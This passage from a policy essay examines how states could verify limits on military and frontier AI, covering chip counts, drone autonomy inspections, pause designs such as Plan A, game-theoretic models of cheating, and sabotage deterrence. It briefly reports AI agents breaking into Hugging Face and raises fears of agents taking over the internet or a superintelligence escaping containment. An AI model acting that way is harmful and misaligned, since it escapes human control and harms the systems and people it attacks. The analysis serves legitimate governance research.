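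Whistleblowers can reveal things that instruments miss, such as a plan to cheat or a new training method. Checking limits on research would depend heavily on them, although *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to do it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes among the tools most ready to use, but cannot say how well they would work against a state that chooses its staff for loyalty. Defectors did expose the Soviet Union's secret breach of the biological weapons treaty, but only after many years.

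Ansari points out that the tools a treaty on frontier AI would need most are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, because physical access can often replace missing technology. But relying on physical access worsens the transparency-security trade-off. An agreement reached soon would have to rely on in-person inspections of data centres, which armed forces have the most reason to refuse.

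### What a chip count can catch

The number of chips needed for a training run is the total number of operations divided by what one chip can do in the time available. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, it performs about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days, so a run of 10^26 operations in that time needs about 29,000 chips. A run of 10^21 operations needs about 29 chips for one day.

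| Training run | Chips and time | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 for 100 days | 29 MW |
| 10^24 operations | 290 for 100 days | 0.3 MW |
| 10^21 operations | 29 for one day | 0.03 MW |
| 4 × 10^19 operations | 1 for just over a day | 0.001 MW |

The assumed speed is realistic for an H100. Meta reported about 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip when training its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations on up to 16,000 H100s. Nvidia's later B200 is a little over twice as fast at the same numerical precision, so about 13,000 of them could replace the 29,000 H100s, but they would still draw more than 10 MW. Frontier training runs have also grown, and outside estimates put some 2025 models at several times 10^26 operations.

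The last row of the table represents a model that a drone might carry. One of the larger versions of YOLO, a popular family of programs that find objects in images, needs about 2.5 × 10^11 operations to examine a picture and about three times as many to learn from it. Training it on 118,000 pictures, each shown 500 times, takes about 4 × 10^19 operations. An army that starts with a published model and teaches it to recognise enemy vehicles needs far fewer operations. Small models use a large chip less efficiently, so the real training time might be several days, but one machine in an ordinary office would be enough.

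Even very strict proposals would not catch such a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed here, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the 10^24 limit, but under two days to finish a run of 10^21 operations.

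The table also shows why a low limit is hard to enforce from space. A run of 10^24 operations needs only 0.3 MW, far less than satellites can reliably detect. A violator could also divide 29,000 chips among 290 sites of 100 each. Linking distant sites slows training, but Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models had up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Better training methods also keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. Enforcement would therefore have to rely mainly on registries and inspections.

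Counting chips also cannot show whether a model is for a law firm or a targeting office, so chip counts are useful for a limit on all frontier development but cannot be used to enforce a rule that applies only to armies.

### Inspecting a weapon's autonomy

Inspectors cannot be sure that a drone will continue to comply with a ban on autonomous weapons, because a software update can turn a legal drone into an illegal one after they have examined it.

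Inspectors could check which version of the software a drone carries without reading the code. A standard calculation turns any file into a short code, or fingerprint, which changes if someone alters the file. If the fingerprint of the software on a drone matches the one its owner declared, the drone carries the declared version that day. A match does not show whether that version lets the drone choose its own targets. Armies at war change their software often, and inspectors would have to sample thousands of drones again after each update.

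Physical features are easier to check but prove less. The drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so no operator could have approved their targets in flight. A treaty could require every armed drone to carry a working radio, and investigators could look for one in the wreckage. But finding a radio would not prove that anyone had used it, and armies would resist a design that fails when the enemy jams the signal.

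Another approach is to record human decisions. Each time an operator approved an attack, the system would store the time, the image and the operator's identity, and immediately send a fingerprint of the record to an inspectorate. The record would stay secret. Months later, inspectors could ask to see a random sample of records and use the fingerprints to check that nobody had rewritten them. If 5% of the recorded attacks lacked a proper approval, a sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance.

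Such a log would help an army control its own forces and would show whether officers spent two minutes or two seconds on each decision. It would be much less effective against deliberate cheating, because a program could produce the approvals automatically and the army could leave its autonomous drones out of the log. Inspectors would need an independent count of attacks to notice the missing ones, and in a war that count would come mostly from the enemy. The sampled images could also reveal where the army's sensors were and what they could see, although sharing them some months later would make this less harmful.

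Investigators can also examine weapons after use. The attacked side usually has the wreckage, so it does not need the attacker's permission. It can look for an antenna, recover the computer and compare the strike with others. But encryption or fire may make the software unreadable. A drone that hit a bus could have chosen it, followed an operator's order or missed something else. Investigators can rarely tell which from one strike, but they may be able to from a pattern across hundreds.

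Logs and wreckage are most useful for checking rules about conduct, such as a ban on autonomous attacks in cities, because repeated violations leave evidence while there is still time to respond. They are of little use for checking a ban on possessing autonomous weapons, because an army could keep the software in storage, comply with every inspection in peacetime, and install it across its fleet the night before an attack.

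## A pause on frontier AI agreed between states

A pause on frontier AI would make inspection easier, because inspectors would watch data centres instead of weapons. They have little hope of finding a targeting program that an army keeps in storage, but a much better chance of finding 29,000 chips and their power supply.

Most of the organisations that would have to pause are civilian companies, but armed forces use their models, for example in Maven, so a company's progress can reach a military headquarters within months. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the use of these models in military systems among the risks of frontier AI, along with instability that could draw major powers into more direct confrontation.

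Governments also fear what a rival's next model might make possible. OpenAI gives the example of missile submarines, which deter an attack because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, it would bring a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the United States had deployed the last of the submarines it now plans. A government that expects its rival to make such a breakthrough first has a reason to speed up, and an agreed pause would weaken that reason for as long as both sides trusted it.

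### What would continue during a pause

A pause on training would not withdraw models already in use, whether in Maven or in a drone, and armies could keep adapting existing models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, so training it further on a billion tokens of military documents would take about 2.4 × 10^21 operations. Sixteen H100 chips could do this in under five days. Even the strict agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would allow such a run without approval.

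Armed forces would probably ask for an exemption, which could undo most of the pause. A general-purpose model is equally capable whether a company or a defence ministry trains it, so a state could move its best researchers and chips into a military laboratory and continue frontier development there. Its rival would have to assume it had done so.

A narrower exemption could let armies run existing models in secret but not train new ones. Inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the secret chips were not being used for training. Governments would have to either admit foreign inspectors to classified data centres or keep the number of chips there too low for frontier training. The second option would reveal less but would limit how many models an army could run.

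### Two designs for a pause

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published their draft agreement in November 2025. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and want nobody to build superintelligence until researchers know how to control it.

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a different deal, called Plan A. The project is a non-profit research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to the deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

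| Clause | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Large training runs, and research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify | New training runs at first; they resume under shared rules, then frontier development stops again in about 2035 |
| Threshold | A ban above 10^24 operations; approval and monitoring above 10^22 | A ceiling on what models can do, which both states raise together until models match top human experts |
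| Who joins first | The United States and China, on a council that can admit others | The United States and China; other states follow the rules in return for shared benefits |
| Inspection | Continuing physical access to chips; interviews with researchers | Nearly all chips in data centres that the other side can audit; open research |
| Enforcement | Sanctions and visa bans, then disruption of the violator's project | Each side can disable the other's data centres |
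| How it ends | When safety research has a record of success lasting years, possibly after decades | In about 2040, or later if the safety problem remains unsolved |

The two designs stop development at very different levels. The limit of 10^24 operations is about one thirty-eighth of the computation Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, so developers could not repeat that 2024 training run. They could keep using existing models, and the draft exempts narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

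Plan A would let AI become far more capable before the long pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, argues that AI systems at the level of top human experts could do much of the research on alignment, which means making AI do what people intend. Guards and monitoring could still keep such systems inside sealed data centres, whereas a superintelligence might escape. Everyone in the world would have access to the resulting models. Plan A would therefore hold back superintelligence but allow armed forces several more years of rapid improvement in planning, cyber operations and weapons design.

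The proposals disagree on whether to restrict research. Scher and colleagues would ban work on more efficient training methods because such methods would let a developer do more with the same chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, which makes it easier to monitor. Under Plan A, research would continue in the open. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, states would first declare their compute and halt new training runs, then resume them under these transparency rules.

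Enforcement under Plan A relies on what its designers call mutually assured compute destruction. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would work only while China kept sending them encrypted messages to continue. If China detected a violation, it could stop the American chips. This would take effect faster than sanctions, but the arrangement would give each state great power over the other's economy. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, notes that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s in the scenario. By then, switching off the data centres would stop much of the work the country depended on.

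Someone also has to decide when to raise the ceiling and what counts as a violation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute but not how they would make decisions together. Scher and colleagues assign these decisions to a council, with a technical body to coordinate limits and inspections. But the United States and China would be the council's only initial members, so it could do little when they disagreed.

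### How long one state can pause alone

A state that stops without an agreement gives up its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues that a leader that pauses may have longer before a follower catches up than the size of its lead suggests, because part of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Suppose a follower is 6 units of capability behind and advances by 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Diffusion is proportional to the gap, so after the leader stops, it falls to 0.4 units a month when the follower has closed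 half the gap, and to almost nothing towards the end. The follower therefore takes about 12 months to catch up, instead of the six it would take at its initial pace.

The full model also lets research speed up as AI improves. Gan again assumes that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, and calculates that diffusion must provide 81% of the follower's initial progress. The leader can therefore stop by itself for at most 12 months without losing its place. It can slow down for longer and stay ahead if it keeps about 0.85% of its compute on capability research.

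A rule that makes one country's AI safer can increase the danger to everyone if a rival country keeps racing. Gan considers a government that slows its companies whenever the monthly risk of catastrophe reaches a set limit. The rule delays the leading country late in development, when its AI is most powerful, and gives its less careful rival time to catch up. In Gan's model, the rule raises the global probability of catastrophe to 97%, from 80% in an unrestricted race.

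A 12-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, reduces that probability to 29%. A mutual pause of 24 months reduces it to 7%. Both figures assume that the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other's project. If the follower's project stays dangerous until it too is finished, the probabilities are 94% and 79% respectively. The benefit of a pause therefore depends heavily on whether the first country to finish can end that danger, and each outcome is only an assumption in the model.

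### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's version of an agreed pause, both states stop capability research and continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but companies keep installing chips, and compute doubles every six months. The later the trailing state starts to cheat, the more chips it has. It would need 12 months to catch the leader if it cheated from the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it started after a year, and 5.74 months if it started after two years.

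The next part of the model covers whether the two states would still want the agreement. Each values mutual restraint at 2.5, a successful breakout at 3.2, an open race at 1.0 and being left behind at 0.6. A state that is caught in time ends up in the open race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 are together worth about 2.5. At that threshold, a state that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

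With a shorter response window, states must monitor more intensively to have the same chance of detection, and monitoring lowers each state's payoff. Neither state will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from mutual restraint and an open race.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of restraint after that cost |
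|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The cost of enough monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, both states would rather race than pay for it. If the leader also needs two months to restart its own programme, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

States could make the agreement last longer. If the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader and lets the leader verify it, restraint becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the agreement holds until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, when the time left in the planned 36-month pause is too short for a cheater to catch up. Doubling the cost prevents an agreement from the start.

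More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. Halving that cost reduces the time needed to 3.45 months, so the two could at least begin an agreement. Lower monitoring costs may therefore determine whether near equals can agree at all.

Most of the inputs are judgments, not measurements. The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 75% chance of catastrophe from unrestricted development in one country come from the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the value of each outcome and the cost of monitoring, and acknowledges having no evidence to guide some of these choices. The 81% share of progress from diffusion is also unmeasured. The finding that growing compute shortens the response window is much better supported than any estimate of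 a particular month.

Other reasonable inputs change the result considerably. The game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in an open race, half the 80% in the simulation of the same race. With the simulation's risks, the leader would at first rather fall behind than restart the race, so its threat to respond would not be credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. If unrestricted development has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, restraint is worth less, and the agreement fails almost immediately.

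The value of cheating also depends on what counts as a successful breakout. In the simulation, a follower that overtakes the paused leader still finishes second, because the leader restarts on schedule and has more compute. Cheating is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. This is plausible for military AI, since a state might use a brief advantage in cyber operations or submarine detection to win a confrontation.

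Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the security risk of inspection that Coe and Vaynman describe. If more frequent checks of data centres reveal more military secrets, states will accept less monitoring than the model allows, and the agreement will fail earlier.

### The 2026 calls to prepare for a slowdown

In 2026, people inside the AI companies began asking governments to make a slowdown possible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the change to several events. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic became the first leading company to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into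 Hugging Face.

A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed on July 28. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories from frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) described the letter's aim as having the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, and the letter did not call for an immediate one.

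Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow down now because AI was speeding up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. An extra year or two of safety research, he thought, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

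- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws to limit how fast AI improves itself, a much weaker measure than a pause, since companies would keep training new models. He also wanted the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

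The people making these proposals have an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slowing it. Rules that slow everyone can protect a leader from its competitors, but they can also reduce its income, so commercial interest alone does not show that Amodei's warning is insincere. Karpf's main concern is whether the industry should regulate itself. Outside evaluators would only partly address this concern if the companies choose them.

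National interests also complicate a pause. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China because AI could alter the balance of power. Amodei likewise presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. Preserving that lead makes the proposal easier to defend in Washington but harder for Beijing to accept.

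Fist and Khan replied to the July letter in a report for IFP, a Washington think tank. They found good evidence that AI is automating more AI research, but less evidence about how much this speeds up progress or how dangerous it would be. They considered "pacing" too vague to guide policy. They would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm, and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to safety research or to wider use of existing AI. They argued that measures taken now should be worthwhile even if the dangers prove small, and should not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage.

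Fist and Khan's approach could slow frontier research while speeding up military adoption, because armed forces are among the users of existing AI. They also want to tighten chip controls to extend the American lead, while using the US-China dialogue to prepare joint guidelines and verification. These aims partly conflict. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion gives the leader almost three more months before the follower catches up. But if the leader could also expect 55% of the control after an open race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from restraint, and the agreement would last until month 10.8 instead of 18.9.

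### Objections and answers

A state could sign the agreement and cheat. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's designers expect investigators to locate 98.5% of existing chips, and calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That would leave time to respond, but the 98.5% figure is optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate implies that about 5% of chips would remain untraced, more than three times the 1.5% that Plan A's designers expect. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, writes that states would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. Even perfect monitoring would not give a state a reason to stay in the agreement once its leaders or its relative power changed.

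A better training method could also make hidden chips more dangerous. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one critic argued that researchers who publish freely will probably discover a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict the spread of such ideas. Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter measures if governments would support them. Another participant pointed out that if both governments secretly held such a method, each could use it without the other noticing. Neither openness nor secrecy solves this problem, so a pause is safest while powerful models still need a lot of compute.

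Opponents in the leading state can object that a pause mainly helps the state that is behind, but whether it does depends on the design. If both states simply stop, the leader keeps its better models, although growing compute makes its lead easier to erase. Plan A's shared ceiling would eliminate that lead, which is one reason its designers expect China to agree. They can reply that the leader trades an advantage of uncertain length for a lower risk of catastrophe, but this will not persuade a government that expects to win and sees little danger in doing so.

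States with equally capable AI models might not stay equally powerful for long. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. Plan A would therefore confine the fastest AI-driven growth to zones that both states monitor. Inspections would then cover factories as well as data centres, including some factories that could make weapons.

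Slowing AI would also delay its benefits, such as new medicines. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Supporters of Plan A reply that the economy would still grow faster than ever before under their slowdown, roughly doubling each year. These growth figures come from a scenario and do not show what would happen under a real agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give up more benefits, because it would keep general-purpose AI near its present level, possibly for decades. Whether that loss is justified depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

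Finally, a pause could end in a burst of rapid AI progress. If compute doubles every six months, the world would have about a thousand times as much after a five-year pause. A state that broke the agreement could then train far larger models almost at once. Forethought compares the unused compute to dry tinder. If catastrophe was nearly certain without a pause, a faster race at the end would make little difference. But if the risk was only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have kept progress gradual, the pause could make catastrophe much more likely.

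Plan A proposes to make sure that a state loses its data centres if it breaks the agreement. This works only if the other side detects the violation and acts before the new models are ready. States could also limit chip production during the pause. A violator would then have less compute to exploit, and the time available to respond would shrink more slowly. But this would also leave fewer chips for medicine, business and military use of existing models, and governments would find the pause harder to defend at home.

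## Slowing the race without an agreement

A government that cannot get an agreement, or would not trust one, can still try to slow its rival. It can reassure the rival so that it develops less military AI out of fear, threaten to sabotage the rival's most dangerous projects, or deny it the chips that frontier AI needs. The rival's reaction determines whether these measures slow the competition or speed it up.

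### The withdrawals of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the nuclear warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,000 weapons. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar withdrawals and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. By the middle of 1992 the two sides had pulled back thousands of weapons, whereas the START treaty on long-range weapons, which they signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate.

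Bush had little to lose by moving first, even if Gorbachev did nothing in return. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so American forces had little use left for nuclear shells in Germany. A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 had also made him worry about who controlled the Soviet ones. The exchange was fast partly because it involved no inspections, but this made later disputes hard to settle. When American officials accused Russia of keeping weapons it had promised to eliminate, the two sides had no agreed way to check.

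A similar exchange over military AI would need steps that are easy to take but slow to reverse. An army needs years to replace destroyed shells, but it can reinstall deleted drone software within hours, so deleting that software would give a rival little reason to do the same.

### What makes a promise believable

A rival may also fear weapons that do not exist yet. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) imagine that the United States is on course for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. China or Russia might attack to prevent this, or develop AI more recklessly to keep up. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince these rivals that it would not use its lead to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling". They set aside the option of not building such AI, so restraint in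 their sense would slow a rival only by making it less afraid.

A state that sends a costly signal accepts a real or possible loss, which makes the signal more informative than an assurance alone. Four kinds of costly signal come from the study of international relations. Foreclosure guarantees, a proposed addition to these, would take away the state's ability to trample on others.

| Commitment | When the state pays | Example for AI | Main weakness |
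|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other states' sovereignty | A dominant state may no longer care about its reputation |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI models obey a rule that protects sovereignty | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding of that research every year | An aggressive state would pay too |
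| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | AI chips placed in a country that could seize them | The chips may be worth little compared with domination |
| Foreclosure guarantee | It gives up the option itself | AI models that refuse to help attack another state, even on government orders | Nobody can yet build such models reliably, or prove that no others exist |

A version of their formal model with invented numbers shows how these costs can fail to signal good faith. Suppose state A will gain a decisive advantage unless state B attacks first, and each would lose 3 in a war. Dominating B would be worth 10 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained A, and peace is worth 0 to both types. B will attack unless A shows good faith by accepting a sunk cost. A restrained A would accept a cost of up to 3 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would accept up to 13, because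 it would avoid the war and later dominate B. B learns nothing from the sunk cost, because an aggressive A would accept any cost that a restrained A would. The same is true of installment costs.

A penalty for breaking a promise can work even if B never learns which type of A it faces, but the penalty has to be large. If an aggressive A would gain 10 by breaking its word and lose 4 in reputation, it would still come out 6 ahead, so it would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it. Only a penalty of at least 10 would remove the temptation.

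Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty that would deter the United States today might not deter it once AI had multiplied its wealth and military strength. Other states punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but that refusal would matter little to a country that no longer needed them. American voters might also not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it.

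A government's promise also weakens when its leaders or their aims change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A signal can show what the current government wants, but an election may replace that government, and the prospect of domination may change the aims of leaders who remain in power. American support for voluntary pledges on military AI has already declined with a change of president. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over any first strike, because laws last longer than speeches. Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, which might not cover an AI attack that ended sooner and involved no soldiers.

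The United States could back its promise not to attack other states by keeping many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and using them remotely. If it broke the promise, the host could destroy the chips. To save them, the United States would have to strike its victim and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking the victim alone. The number of chips held abroad could rise as the American economy grew, so that the penalty would not weaken. But Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

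A foreclosure guarantee would be more reassuring but even harder to arrange. Users can often get AI models to do things their developers tried to prevent. A model that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that the armed forces could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor without the safeguard. Weapons could carry limits too, though a rival would still fear those without them. Missiles that disabled themselves on entering a rival's airspace would only need to track their own location. Missiles that fired only in response to aggression would have to detect an attack, and either side might try to fool them.

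State A can more easily reassure its rival, B, if B is unsure what to expect. Suppose B considers being trampled five times as bad as a war that would prevent it. B should then attack only if it puts the chance of being trampled above 20%. Suppose also that B puts a 60% chance on each of three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that A will get one, and that A would then trample B. The combined chance is about 22%, so B attacks. If A's promises lower the chance that it would use its advantage to trample B to 50%, the combined chance falls to 18%, and B waits. Patell and Guest consider such uncertainty more realistic than certainty that the United States will dominate. A's promises need to hold only until B catches up or finds another defence.

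### Threatening to sabotage the rival

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the others through AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The name recalls mutual assured destruction. But nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before its owner can finish it. It would work in four steps:

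1. Each state watches the other's AI projects for a bid for dominance.
2. If it sees one, it warns the rival to stop.
3. If the rival continues, it sabotages the project, at first covertly and then through open cyberattacks.
4. If that fails, it escalates to missile strikes on data centres and finally to attacks on targets outside the AI industry.

The prospect of these steps is meant to deter both states from making a bid. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers this promising because two states that deter each other would both slow down.

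The monitoring would have to be far more accurate than it is now. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because new algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US policymakers even though they were already watching China's AI industry. AI development is also spread over many companies and sites. And a government that discovers foreign spies in its laboratories cannot easily tell whether they came to measure its progress or to steal its methods. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common assumption that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence.

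Even fairly good monitoring could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to a breakthrough, and that monitoring detects 90% of such cases but also raises a false alarm in 20% of the others. By Bayes' rule, an alarm is then correct only 19% of the time, so a state that acted on every alarm would sabotage an innocent project about four times out of five.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would reduce the number of false alarms. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot detect without the inspections. MIRI sees a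 way out only if the state threatens other targets, such as assets unrelated to dangerous AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the uncertainty would exist without MAIM, but a policy of attacking on uncertain evidence makes each error more harmful.

The warning needs a red line that both states understand. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observes that nuclear deterrence has one because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large number of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. They expect such a project to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to disrupt it. MIRI responds that the project might succeed sooner, and that a state could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Models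 that get better at programming also get better at AI research, so ordinary commercial progress would bring every leading company closer to the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested them. But an attack on a power grid is a visible event, whereas AI takes over research gradually. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, for example, and other governments have no obvious way to tell whether this is too much automation.

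Hendrycks and Khoja add that early sabotage can itself show a rival which activities other states will not tolerate. This conflicts with another of their arguments, that sabotage deters even if the victim does not know who did it. An anonymous attack may make a project riskier, but the victim cannot learn from it which activity to stop or whom to negotiate with.

### What sabotage could achieve

States have sabotaged rivals' weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. Iran and Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. According to the same paper, mutual threats are stable only if each state can see the other's projects and damage them.

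Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Companies protect their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years. But MIRI points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A company whose training run failed could restart from a saved copy, and it uses several types of chip in several places. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both kept making progress, but more slowly.

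MIRI treats a mere delay as a failure, since it may not deter a state that hopes to dominate the world. But repeated delays would still slow the race. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make the related objection that a state which halts its programme loses roughly what sabotage would have taken from it, so a state with even a small chance of escaping sabotage might continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. It would also reveal its intentions by refusing inspections, and its rivals could then justify stronger measures.

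Those stronger measures are the most dangerous part of the plan. MIRI argues that if sabotage only delays a project, a state has to threaten wider punishment to deter its rival, which makes uncontrolled escalation more likely. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better defences could have the same effect. If AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left.

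Mazarr doubts that even missiles would be enough. He writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and his co-authors at RAND feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that starting with minor attacks gives both sides time to negotiate, and that states would be tempted to attack even without an agreed set of steps. Their answer is plausible for cyberattacks, which rival powers already carry out against each other, but much less so for strikes on a nuclear power's territory, where a government may have to respond before it knows how far the attacker intends to go.

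Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tries to estimate whether the threat would slow AI development. He takes the case of an American lead and makes three judgments:

- a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
- a 60% chance that, if so, China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage
- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war

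Multiplying these three estimates gives about 25%, but the result would be 15% if each were ten percentage points lower and 39% if each were ten points higher. Delaney also suggests that Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because Russia has little hope of competing in AI.

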